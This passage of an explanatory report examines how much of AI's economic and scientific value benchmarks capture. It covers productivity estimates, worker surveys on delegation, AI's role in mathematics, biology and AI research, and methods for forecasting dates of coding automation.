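| Share of work affected | Average cost saving | Gain by simple multiplication | Gain by the speed-up formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14% | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| 20% (all exposed tasks) | 14% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 14% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |

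Acemoglu's result is small because both inputs are small. The first in particular now looks too low, because it relies on exposure ratings from 2023 and current models can attempt many more tasks. Multiplying the two inputs also understates the gain when the savings are large.

Acemoglu thinks that even his estimate of a 0.66% gain could be too high. The early evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn, while some of the later effects will have to come from hard-to-learn tasks, where the right decision depends on context and nobody can measure success objectively. Benchmark developers leave out much the same tasks. If a quarter of the affected work were hard to learn and AI saved only half as much on it, the gain would fall from 0.66% to about 0.58%. This reduction is small in Acemoglu's own calculation, but it would be much larger if most of the affected work were hard to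 learn.

Jones and Tonetti report that in 2024 Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and, using a similar method, estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with his estimate of less than 0.1. Over ten years, their estimate comes to about 7%, roughly what Acemoglu's method gives if AI affects half of all work. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more to the scope of his analysis, arguing that he draws conclusions about the whole economy after excluding the most important ways AI could affect it.

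Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, add adoption to the calculation. They distinguish a task, such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of it, such as reviewing one contract. Productivity then rises by approximately

labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × share of their instances done with AI × gain per instance

In the middle scenario for the start of 2030, the productivity gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. The last factor, 0.45, is the gain per instance in logarithms, equivalent to a 36% fall in cost. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest in more capital and shift work to that capital.

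| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving per instance | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Korinek and colleagues wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which sells AI. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The 14% comes from data on what people use Anthropic's model Claude for at work, and the 2030 values come from ratings of which tasks AI could feasibly help with. None of the shares comes from benchmark scores. The output estimate therefore relies on someone's judgement of short task descriptions.

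### Firms can change the job

All these calculations assume a fixed list of tasks, but firms can also reorganise the work to need less of what AI does badly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. AI can help a person with a step, or it can do several consecutive steps, which they call a chain.

Suppose preparing a client's accounts takes five steps, and each handover to the AI and back takes an employee 15 minutes of instructions and checking. If the AI can do only steps one, three and five, the employee spends 45 minutes on handovers and still has to do steps two and four. If the next model can also do those two steps, the whole job needs only one 15-minute handover, so a modest improvement in AI removes all the manual work and two thirds of the handover time. The firm may even let the AI do a step that the employee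 does better, because the time lost to an extra handover would outweigh the gain in quality.

Demirer and colleagues also report evidence for this pattern. The steps that AI does tend to be next to each other, and jobs in which the steps suited to AI are scattered use it less. Gains could therefore stay small for some time and then come quickly, so a forecast that multiplies today's share by today's saving could be too high or too low.

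*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that firms may redraw the boundaries between jobs even where AI automates nothing, if it reduces how much information is lost when one person passes work to another. Where AI does automate a task, firms may also keep a senior job intact while eliminating the junior role that used to handle the task. In an accounting firm, for example, the partner might keep meeting clients and use AI to reconcile accounts, while the firm stops hiring people to do the reconciliations.

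A firm can also move work to its customers. Many airline passengers now check themselves in, and an accounting firm could make clients upload and label every document through a form. Suppose AI can instantly do 20 of the accountant's 40 hours of work, so output per accountant can double. If clients take over five of the remaining 20 hours, output per accountant can rise by a factor of 2.7. But if clients need seven hours for what the accountant did in five, the firm looks more productive even though people spend more time on the task in total. A new firm that takes only simple, well-documented clients could leave much of the difficult work to its competitors.

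In other cases, people find new work that AI can't do. Epoch AI's staff used to prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions. If Claude writes better questions than they do, the host contributes mainly by understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions, with a sense of what listeners will be curious about. Anyone who thought the job was "just" writing questions would have predicted its automation too early. Epoch AI notes that people often discover such bottlenecks only when they reach them.

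The two arguments shift a forecast in opposite directions, because reorganisation lets a firm automate more than its current task list suggests, while new bottlenecks keep people employed after AI has done everything on the list. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't include either effect very directly. It has a fixed set of tasks that people have always done, such as tilling the soil, and treats inventions, from the ox and plough to the tractor with GPS, as new procedures for doing them. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version with new goods and new tasks, and report that many of its predictions were the same.

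### How much of a task do people hand over?

Surveys show that many people use AI at work, but mostly for part of a task. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults about ten common office tasks. Among people who did each task, the share who used AI for it ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing software and computer systems, according to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). AI did all or nearly all of the task for 10% of those designing software, and for fewer than 7% of those doing any other task.

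Workers said they saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it, though people may hand over whole tasks mainly where AI is already good. About one task in six took longer than before, perhaps in some cases because people did more or better work. Among workers who read documents for their job, 39% used AI for it. If about 40% of those users saved time, only about 16% of everyone who does that task saved any.

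Workers used 6% of AI outputs without changes and another 60% with only minor edits, while they substantially reworked or redid 5%. The 6% is the closest equivalent to an acceptance rate, though people may change a few words in a draft that was already usable. These results look better than those from Epoch AI's tests on its own work, in which Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. One likely reason is that workers choose which tasks to give the AI, and so avoid many that it would fail at.

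The Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies what people do with Claude, seems to show much more delegation. It counts use as automation when the user delegates the work and Claude carries it out. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up 77% of business use through its API, which connects Claude to a company's own software, and about 50% of use on its chat website. By November 2025, automation made up 45% of Claude conversations, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*.

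These figures count conversations, not tasks, so they don't contradict Epoch AI's survey. An accountant doing a reconciliation might ask Claude for a spreadsheet formula and paste it in without further discussion. Anthropic would presumably count this conversation as automation, but the accountant would say AI did a small part of the reconciliation.

Claude users are more optimistic about what AI could do. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that about half of the 9,700 users Anthropic surveyed for its June 2026 index thought AI could already handle at least 50% of their work tasks. These people chose to use Claude, so their work is probably better suited to AI than average. Their answers also don't show how much correction the AI's work would need.

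Only a minority of the general workforce uses AI regularly. *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (The Common Sense, 2026) reports Gallup's results for early 2026. 50% of employed adults used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 28% did so a few times a week and 13% daily. Use is growing, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* puts it at 44% of employed adults, up from 32% in late 2024.

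### Missing ability, slow adoption or late statistics?

GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval, but in February 2026 Epoch AI described AI's economic effects as muted. In September, Korinek and colleagues wrote that AI's overall effects on the labour market had been "relatively muted", with mixed evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations. In Epoch AI's July survey, 20% of workers said that AI now did all or nearly all of a task they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. This shift need not lower employment. In an earlier Epoch AI survey, described in Allwork.Space's *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (2026), 20% of full-time workers said AI had taken over parts of their job, and 15% said it had let them take on new kinds of work.

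Small effects are roughly what current use should produce. Putting the mid-2026 values into Korinek and colleagues' formula gives a total productivity gain of

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.25%

or 0.38% with their highest gain per instance. They assume that productivity would grow by 1% a year without AI, so the whole effect so far equals three to five months of ordinary growth. National statistics could easily miss that, and a forecaster can't conclude much about AI's abilities from the fact that they show no boom.

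Slow adoption is clearly part of the explanation. If people used AI for every instance of the affected tasks instead of one in ten, the same calculation would give a gain of 2.5% to 3.8%. But people may also use AI less because it can't do the work well enough. A task enters the 14% only when enough people use Claude for it, so people who tried AI on a task and gave up lower the figure just as people who never tried do.

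Field trials and data from the most advanced firms suggest that people get 35% to 57% more done in the same time when they use AI (a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms). An estimate from Claude conversations is about 400% more (1.6 in logarithms). Part of the gap may be time that people spend on checking and on steps outside the conversation. If so, the Claude estimate covers only the tasks AI does well, while the lower figures also cover the work around them, and better adoption alone won't close the gap.

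Late or incomplete statistics probably matter as well. GDP leaves out most of what people do with AI at home, and it can miss improvements in quality. If an accountant spends an hour saved by AI on a more careful review and charges the same fee, measured output doesn't rise.

Comparing firms would help separate these explanations. If ability is the main limit, firms with the best tools and years of practice should still use AI mostly for parts of tasks, and their gains should rise only when better models come out. If adoption is the limit, these firms should already be far ahead of similar firms that started late, and the late starters should catch up even without new models. If the statistics are the problem, company accounts and payrolls should show large changes that the national figures don't yet include.

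We won't know soon which of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios is closest, because all three start from the same values in mid-2026 and almost all the difference between them comes after 2027. Until then, the share of tasks that people hand over whole may be more informative than GDP, and Epoch AI expects more disruption to jobs if that share rises. Epoch AI began a monthly survey in October (*Polling on AI usage*, 2026), which should make changes in use easier to follow, although some of its questions differ from those asked in March and July. If daily use doubles while AI still does nearly all of the work on fewer than one task in ten, AI's lack of ability will look like the better explanation.

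## How much of scientific research do benchmarks capture?

Benchmarks test the middle of research, where someone works on a well-defined problem, much better than the beginning or the end. A scientist first has to choose a question and design a study. After running the study and analysing the data, they have to judge whether the result means what it seems to mean, and then persuade other people.

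The benchmarks with the best-known scores test how well models solve problems set by someone else. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of very hard maths problems whose answers a program can check. By September 2026 models scored 94% on it, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many disciplines, and Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The question writers already knew the answers, so both tests leave out most of what makes research uncertain.

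Few tests exist for the other steps. The table lists the closest ones, including two from earlier sections: MirrorCode, in which a model rebuilds an existing program, and Epoch AI's trial of its staff's tasks.

| Step | Closest test | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | No standard benchmark | – |
| Designing a study | Research design tasks in Epoch AI's trial | Best models met 65% of criteria across all 11 tasks, with no output acceptable |
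| Running it in software | MirrorCode | One program of 16,000 lines rebuilt, failing one of 2,001 tests |
| Running it in a laboratory | No standard benchmark | – |
| Analysing and solving | FrontierMath | 94% |
| Judging the result | Only as part of longer tasks, as in Epoch AI's trial | As for designing a study |
| Persuading others | No standard benchmark | – |

Even the filled rows overstate how much of the work benchmarks capture. Rebuilding a program takes some of the same skills as running a computer experiment, but the model always has the original program to compare its version with. The best evidence on judgement comes from Epoch AI's trial, where GPT-6 Astra mistook missing answers for a discovery.

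Choosing a research question is especially hard to test because it can take ten years to find out whether the choice was good. A benchmark developer could show models pairs of old research proposals and ask which one succeeded. But the models have probably read about the outcome, and proposals that nobody funded have no outcome.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics is the field where tests come closest to the actual work. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so no expert has to judge whether the argument is convincing. The test can also be a real research problem, such as an open conjecture, and a model that proves it has done what mathematicians were trying to do. By comparison, a model that prepares journal entries from a tidy set of files has done only part of an accountant's task. People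 still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant, since a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass.

AI now solves problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. In September 2026, it solved one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems, as Gans (2026) recounts in *The Mathematicians are struggling*. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems, and a version of the proof for Lean, a proof-checking program. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November.

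The originality of these solutions is harder to judge. Epoch AI has a separate benchmark for this, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of unsolved problems that seem likely to need a new idea. In August, Epoch AI's impression from mathematicians was still that AI's insights were all of a kind that people regularly have. That may already be out of date. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof invents a completely new construction.

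### The medallists' objection

Many mathematicians were alarmed when AI solved the Millennium Prize problem. About a week later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (posted by Terence Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but write that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

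This is partly an argument about measurement. When a person solved a famous problem, other mathematicians could assume that the solution contained a new insight and that at least one person understood it. They then spent years discussing and simplifying it, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI company can produce a proof without the new insight, the human understanding or the later work of explaining it. The medallists complain that such solutions often appear in a rush, before anyone has identified the new methods or properly cited earlier work.

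People also learn from problems they fail to solve. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the first differences are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the next are 12, 18 and 24, and the last are 6 and 6. He found that the differences end in a constant for every power. This didn't prove the theorem, so he would have scored zero on a benchmark, but it helped him understand polynomials when he studied them later. Gans makes a similar point about library shelves. Before people could search online, they often went looking for one book and found a more useful one beside it.

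Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, didn't sign the declaration. He thinks some mathematicians want understanding above all and solve problems to get it, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and seek understanding to help them do it. He thinks the declaration comes close to stating that the second group has the wrong attitude.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen goes further, arguing that a machine-checked proof gives mathematicians a new tool even before anyone understands it, because they already routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. For example, someone who needs to know that an algorithm always finishes can use a theorem establishing this as soon as its proof passes the check. Nguyen works at Google DeepMind, which develops AI systems for mathematics, but his argument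 doesn't depend on that.

In the other response, the postdoc M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding but blames the profession's own incentives. Departments count papers, and journals compete for results. Any flaws in measuring mathematical value this way existed before AI. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without catching up in other respects.

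A solved problem seems to be a result in its own right, because other people can build on it, but it is now weaker evidence of everything that used to come with it. Forecasters would conclude that benchmarks capture most of mathematics if they counted theorems, but a much smaller share if they counted working hours, because mathematicians also supervise students, give talks, referee papers and decide which problems are worth attempting.

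Some parts of research may be hard to test because software can't check them. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have thought of an idea. Proofs usually start with definitions, but a motivated explanation may start with a simple idea that turns out to be wrong, and it introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. Sanderson makes videos about mathematics and admits that the proposal could look self-serving. He also concedes that "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations", referring to the software that checks formal proofs.

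He does suggest a partial check, which is to ask whether it is clear where each new idea comes from. This resembles a rubric with one criterion per idea, so developers could build a benchmark from it, with mathematicians as graders. The grades would depend on the grader, since a specialist may find a step natural when a student can't see where it comes from.

The profession hasn't rewarded this work much either. Gowers estimated that he spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide with many such explanations. He said he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without his Fields Medal.

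### AI research, where companies measure themselves

AI research has more detailed data on how much of its work AI does than any other science, because AI companies can examine what their own researchers ask AI agents to do. Public benchmarks contribute less to this evidence. Epoch AI points out that the most important AI research happens inside companies, where outsiders can't observe it well, and that realistic experiments need many expensive chips.

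Epoch AI (2026) argues that O*NET's tasks are too coarse to track automation in AI research, even in the occupations closest to it. OpenAI's estimates illustrate the problem. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates that its agents succeed without human help 79% of the time when they monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they write code for the software that runs finished models for users. A list with a single task such as "develop and maintain research software" would combine these two kinds of work, and an average success rate would hide the difference between them.

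Epoch AI therefore made its own list of six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used the list to sort what the company's agents write. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents did more of everything, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

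That share is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so it probably understates planning. An agent may need one paragraph to recommend dropping a project but thousands of lines to code it. The share is also small because, according to OpenAI, people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

In autumn 2026, three organizations tried to quantify AI's contribution to research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates the share of delegated tasks that agents complete. Anthropic estimated how much of its research and development Claude leads. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic's models improve.

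| Source | Estimate | Compared with | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks completed without help | Tasks that researchers gave to agents | Tasks they kept for themselves |
| Anthropic | 26% of research and development led by Claude | The company's research and development, as rated by its own models | How much supervision the work needed |
| METR | Models improving about twice as fast | Anthropic's own pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | Work that benchmarks don't test |

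### What OpenAI's 46% counts

In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November report used an updated method and estimated that success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%.

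Suppose researchers have 100 tasks that would take two to four hours each. They give 50 to agents, and the classifier can tell how 40 of those turned out. A 46% success rate on those 40 means agents completed about 18% of the original 100 tasks, or 28% if they also succeeded at all ten unclear ones. OpenAI hasn't said what share of such tasks researchers delegate, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real numbers.

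The rise since March is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they now give agents harder tasks of the same length, the agents have improved by more than the figures show. But part of the rise may come from researchers learning to choose tasks that agents are good at.

Success without help is a demanding standard, and whether agents meet it affects how much time they save. From January to July, agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. These tasks can still be worth delegating, since a single intervention may take only ten minutes.

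Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. This sign of progress is small and comes from one company, but it doesn't depend on a classifier. It shows agents replacing help that people used to ask colleagues for, which no benchmark tests directly.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If a team's output were proportional to its staff, a researcher who valued the agents as much as 40% of the staff would be estimating that agents multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. The real multiplier is probably lower, because people share ideas and equipment, so a team that loses 40% of its staff usually loses less than 40% of its output. The question was also hypothetical.

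### More code, same bottleneck

Counts of code or experiments don't rely on anyone's opinion, but they can rise much faster than research does. In a discussion of Anthropic's code output, Thomas Kwa considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and each finished project needs the same amount of code as before. If coding becomes instant, the researcher has twice as much time for everything else, and so finishes twice as many projects and uses twice as much code.

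If code output rises tenfold, most of the extra code must be less valuable, such as quick tests of ideas that nobody would have bothered to try before. Some of those tests will be useful, but a company that writes ten times as much code could still be making progress only about twice as fast, or less.

OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to limit progress. It lists computing power as another constraint, one that may become more important as others disappear.

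Anthropic's estimate covers all of its research and development instead of a selected set of tasks, so it comes closer to a captured share than OpenAI's does. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic's own models rated the work, and some AI graders favour their own output. The estimate also depends on what counts as leading. If a researcher chooses the experiment and Claude does everything after that, raters could disagree about which of them led.

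Surveying employees also has problems. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions.

### Does faster work produce better models faster?

METR measured the results of the research instead of the tasks involved. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

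The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its recent progress look better. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

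METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times its original level, and AI would have raised it from there to 2, a factor of roughly 1.7. This matches the calculation from OpenAI's survey, but both numbers are too rough for the agreement to mean much. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

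Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect in informal polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. If both numbers were right, the speed-up formula would imply that AI speeds up only about 55% of the research process, since 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) is about 2. Much of the rest may be time spent waiting for training runs, even when an experiment takes just an afternoon to set up. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and people may also overestimate how much faster they work.

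All of this describes progress on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it's unclear how far the results apply to more complex work. The index may also overstate progress on other work, because developers can most easily train models on tasks they can grade. But METR also used evidence other than benchmarks, and better performance on well-specified tasks is itself useful to a company whose researchers delegate such tasks all day.

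Outsiders can't check much of that other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Anthropic had publicly stated in August that AI didn't yet make its research twice as fast, although METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the company's risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

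Better measurements may not come soon. METR also evaluates public models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's own benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so scores understate the differences in ability between its newest models.

### Biology, where experiments take weeks

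A mathematician can check an AI's proof in minutes, and an AI researcher can often test an idea overnight, but a biologist may have to wait a month for cells to grow. Suppose one round of research takes a week to plan, four weeks in the laboratory and a week to analyse. If AI did the planning and analysis instantly, each round would take four weeks instead of six, and the laboratory would complete rounds 1.5 times as fast. Even perfect benchmarks for planning and analysis would provide evidence about only two of the six weeks.

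AI could help more by choosing better experiments. If the biologist normally needs ten rounds of six weeks each to find something that works, the project takes 60 weeks. With quicker planning and analysis as well as better choices, it might take five rounds of four weeks each, or 20 weeks, which is three times as fast. Shortening the rounds speeds up the project by a factor of 1.5, and needing fewer of them speeds it up by a factor of 2. No standard benchmark measures how well AI chooses experiments, which is the source of the larger gain. A laboratory with enough money could also run all ten experiments at once, but it would still need four weeks.

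Biologists already use AI widely. In an October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using a language model. That is nearly the share that acknowledged using specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence.

The 17% doesn't measure how much of the research AI did. A team might acknowledge a language model for correcting its English or for analysing all its data, and other teams may use one without mentioning it. If teams mostly use these models for writing and programming, the share could rise to 100% without discoveries becoming much more frequent.

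AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes are sometimes accurate enough for a biologist to skip an experiment that might have taken months. Researchers could test it well by comparing its predictions with the many protein shapes that laboratories had already measured. But doctors can't tell from a protein's shape whether a drug that attaches to it will help patients, so they still need clinical trials.

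Benchmarks for most other experiments are harder to make. The only sure way to grade a proposed experiment is to run it, which costs as much as the research. Developers can ask models to predict results that scientists have already published, but the papers may be in the models' training data, and scientists publish successes more often than failures. A model that always predicted success could do well on such a test and still waste a laboratory's time on experiments that fail.

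Laboratories could avoid both problems by having models predict the results of experiments that are already planned. This would cost little beyond the model's fee and would include experiments that fail. After a few hundred experiments, a laboratory would know which kinds of results AI predicts well enough to skip the measurement, and forecasters would have some evidence of how much the time experiments take will continue to limit progress.

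## How do forecasters get from scores to dates, and how much depends on untested work?

Most forecasters estimate when AI could do a job by extending a measured trend and deciding what level it must reach. The trend comes mainly from tested work. Forecasters account for the rest of the job when they choose that level, and reasonable choices can move the date by years.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

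The simplest method uses METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A forecast then takes three steps.

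1. Choose the horizon that the job requires, such as 160 hours, or about a month of work.
2. Count the doublings. Going from 40 hours to 160 takes two.
3. Multiply by the doubling time. Two doublings take about seven months, which gives mid-2027.

If the job requires a horizon of a year (2,000 hours), the date moves to the summer of 2028. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds seven to nine months, assuming the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

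The first step contains the assumption about untested work. METR's tasks are mostly software, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An AI system could have a month-long horizon in software but a much shorter one in accounting.

Even for coding, forecasters disagree widely about the horizon required. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used this method to date the first "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough, while Lifland's estimate was ten years. At the doubling time they used, 4.5 months, the horizon would take 28 months to grow from the lower figure to the higher. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real tasks timed with the best engineers, but raised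 this to ten years to account for the gap between real work and METR's tasks, and for METR's way of timing people.

These judgements can change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary for a similar milestone from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the horizon doubling every four months, this brought the date forward by about six months.

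The shape of the trend can matter even more. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40% to 45% chance that doublings would speed up, with each taking 10% less time than the one before. One reason is that someone who can manage a one-month project may need little extra skill for a two-month one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the trend reaches every horizon, however long, by December 2028. Raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200 years then adds only four months, compared with 31 if the doubling time stays constant. Assuming accelerating doublings therefore means that untested work has little effect on the forecast date, provided that such work follows the same trend.

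Growth could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that it would in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of AI companies' computing budgets. There was no sign of a slowdown by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year.

### Adding time for each missing ability

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent, both during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast accompanied it and included a second method, "benchmarks and gaps".

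1. Predict when AI will master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with objective scores. They drew an S-shaped curve through past top scores and got 2026.
2. List the abilities that AI will still lack at that point.
3. Estimate how many months each would take at the 2024 rate of progress.
4. Add up the months, then allow for AI speeding up its own development and for companies having better models than the public does.

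The table gives the median estimates in months, including those of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Missing ability | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague request, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
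| Specialising in AI companies' own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Working faster and more cheaply | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a guide, because the forecasters combined whole ranges of estimates, not just medians. Lifland and Jurkovic had fairly good data only on task length and on cost and speed. FutureSearch's estimates for the other five rows add up to 48 months and Lifland's to 18, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between their totals.

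To estimate the third row, the forecasters looked at how much worse AI did on RE-Bench when it couldn't make many attempts and keep the best-scoring one. This is a sensible use of the available data, but an engineer with a vague request also has to find out what the client wants, which RE-Bench doesn't test because its tasks have no client.

The last row covers abilities nobody had thought of. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this method has a poor record, because people are bad at guessing which abilities a task requires and discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. For example, someone listing the abilities AI needs for accounting might include reading messy ledgers but leave out noticing when an employee avoids a question.

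With this method, the median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch settled on November 2033 after considering other factors. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a bug in their code that overstated how much AI would speed up its own development and shifted the median by about nine months. These dates are all for coding, so a forecast for accountants would need more rows.

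### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has since developed a new model that predicts when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder. The first version relied on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does, so in August they added two other measures, coding uplift and revenue.

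Coding uplift is how many times as fast engineers work with AI. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that the milestone would require an uplift of 20. The time needed is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

which gives May 2028. Uplift is a better guide to untested work than a benchmark score is, because engineers gain less time if they have to explain the project to the AI or repair its code. But estimates of it vary a lot. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its own figures were too low, since people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would move the date back a year.

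Revenue also reflects some untested work, because customers presumably pay for what they can use, whether or not a benchmark covers it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters still have to guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone.

The full model also has a setting for how difficult the remaining coding tasks are. Suppose AI can do 95% of them. If the other 5% are only slightly harder, the next AI model may do them all, but if a few are much harder, companies could need engineers for many more generations of AI models. Success on the first 95% doesn't show which is true. Older forecasting models needed a similar assumption. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two that estimated how much more computing power it would take to go from automating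 20% of tasks to automating all of them.

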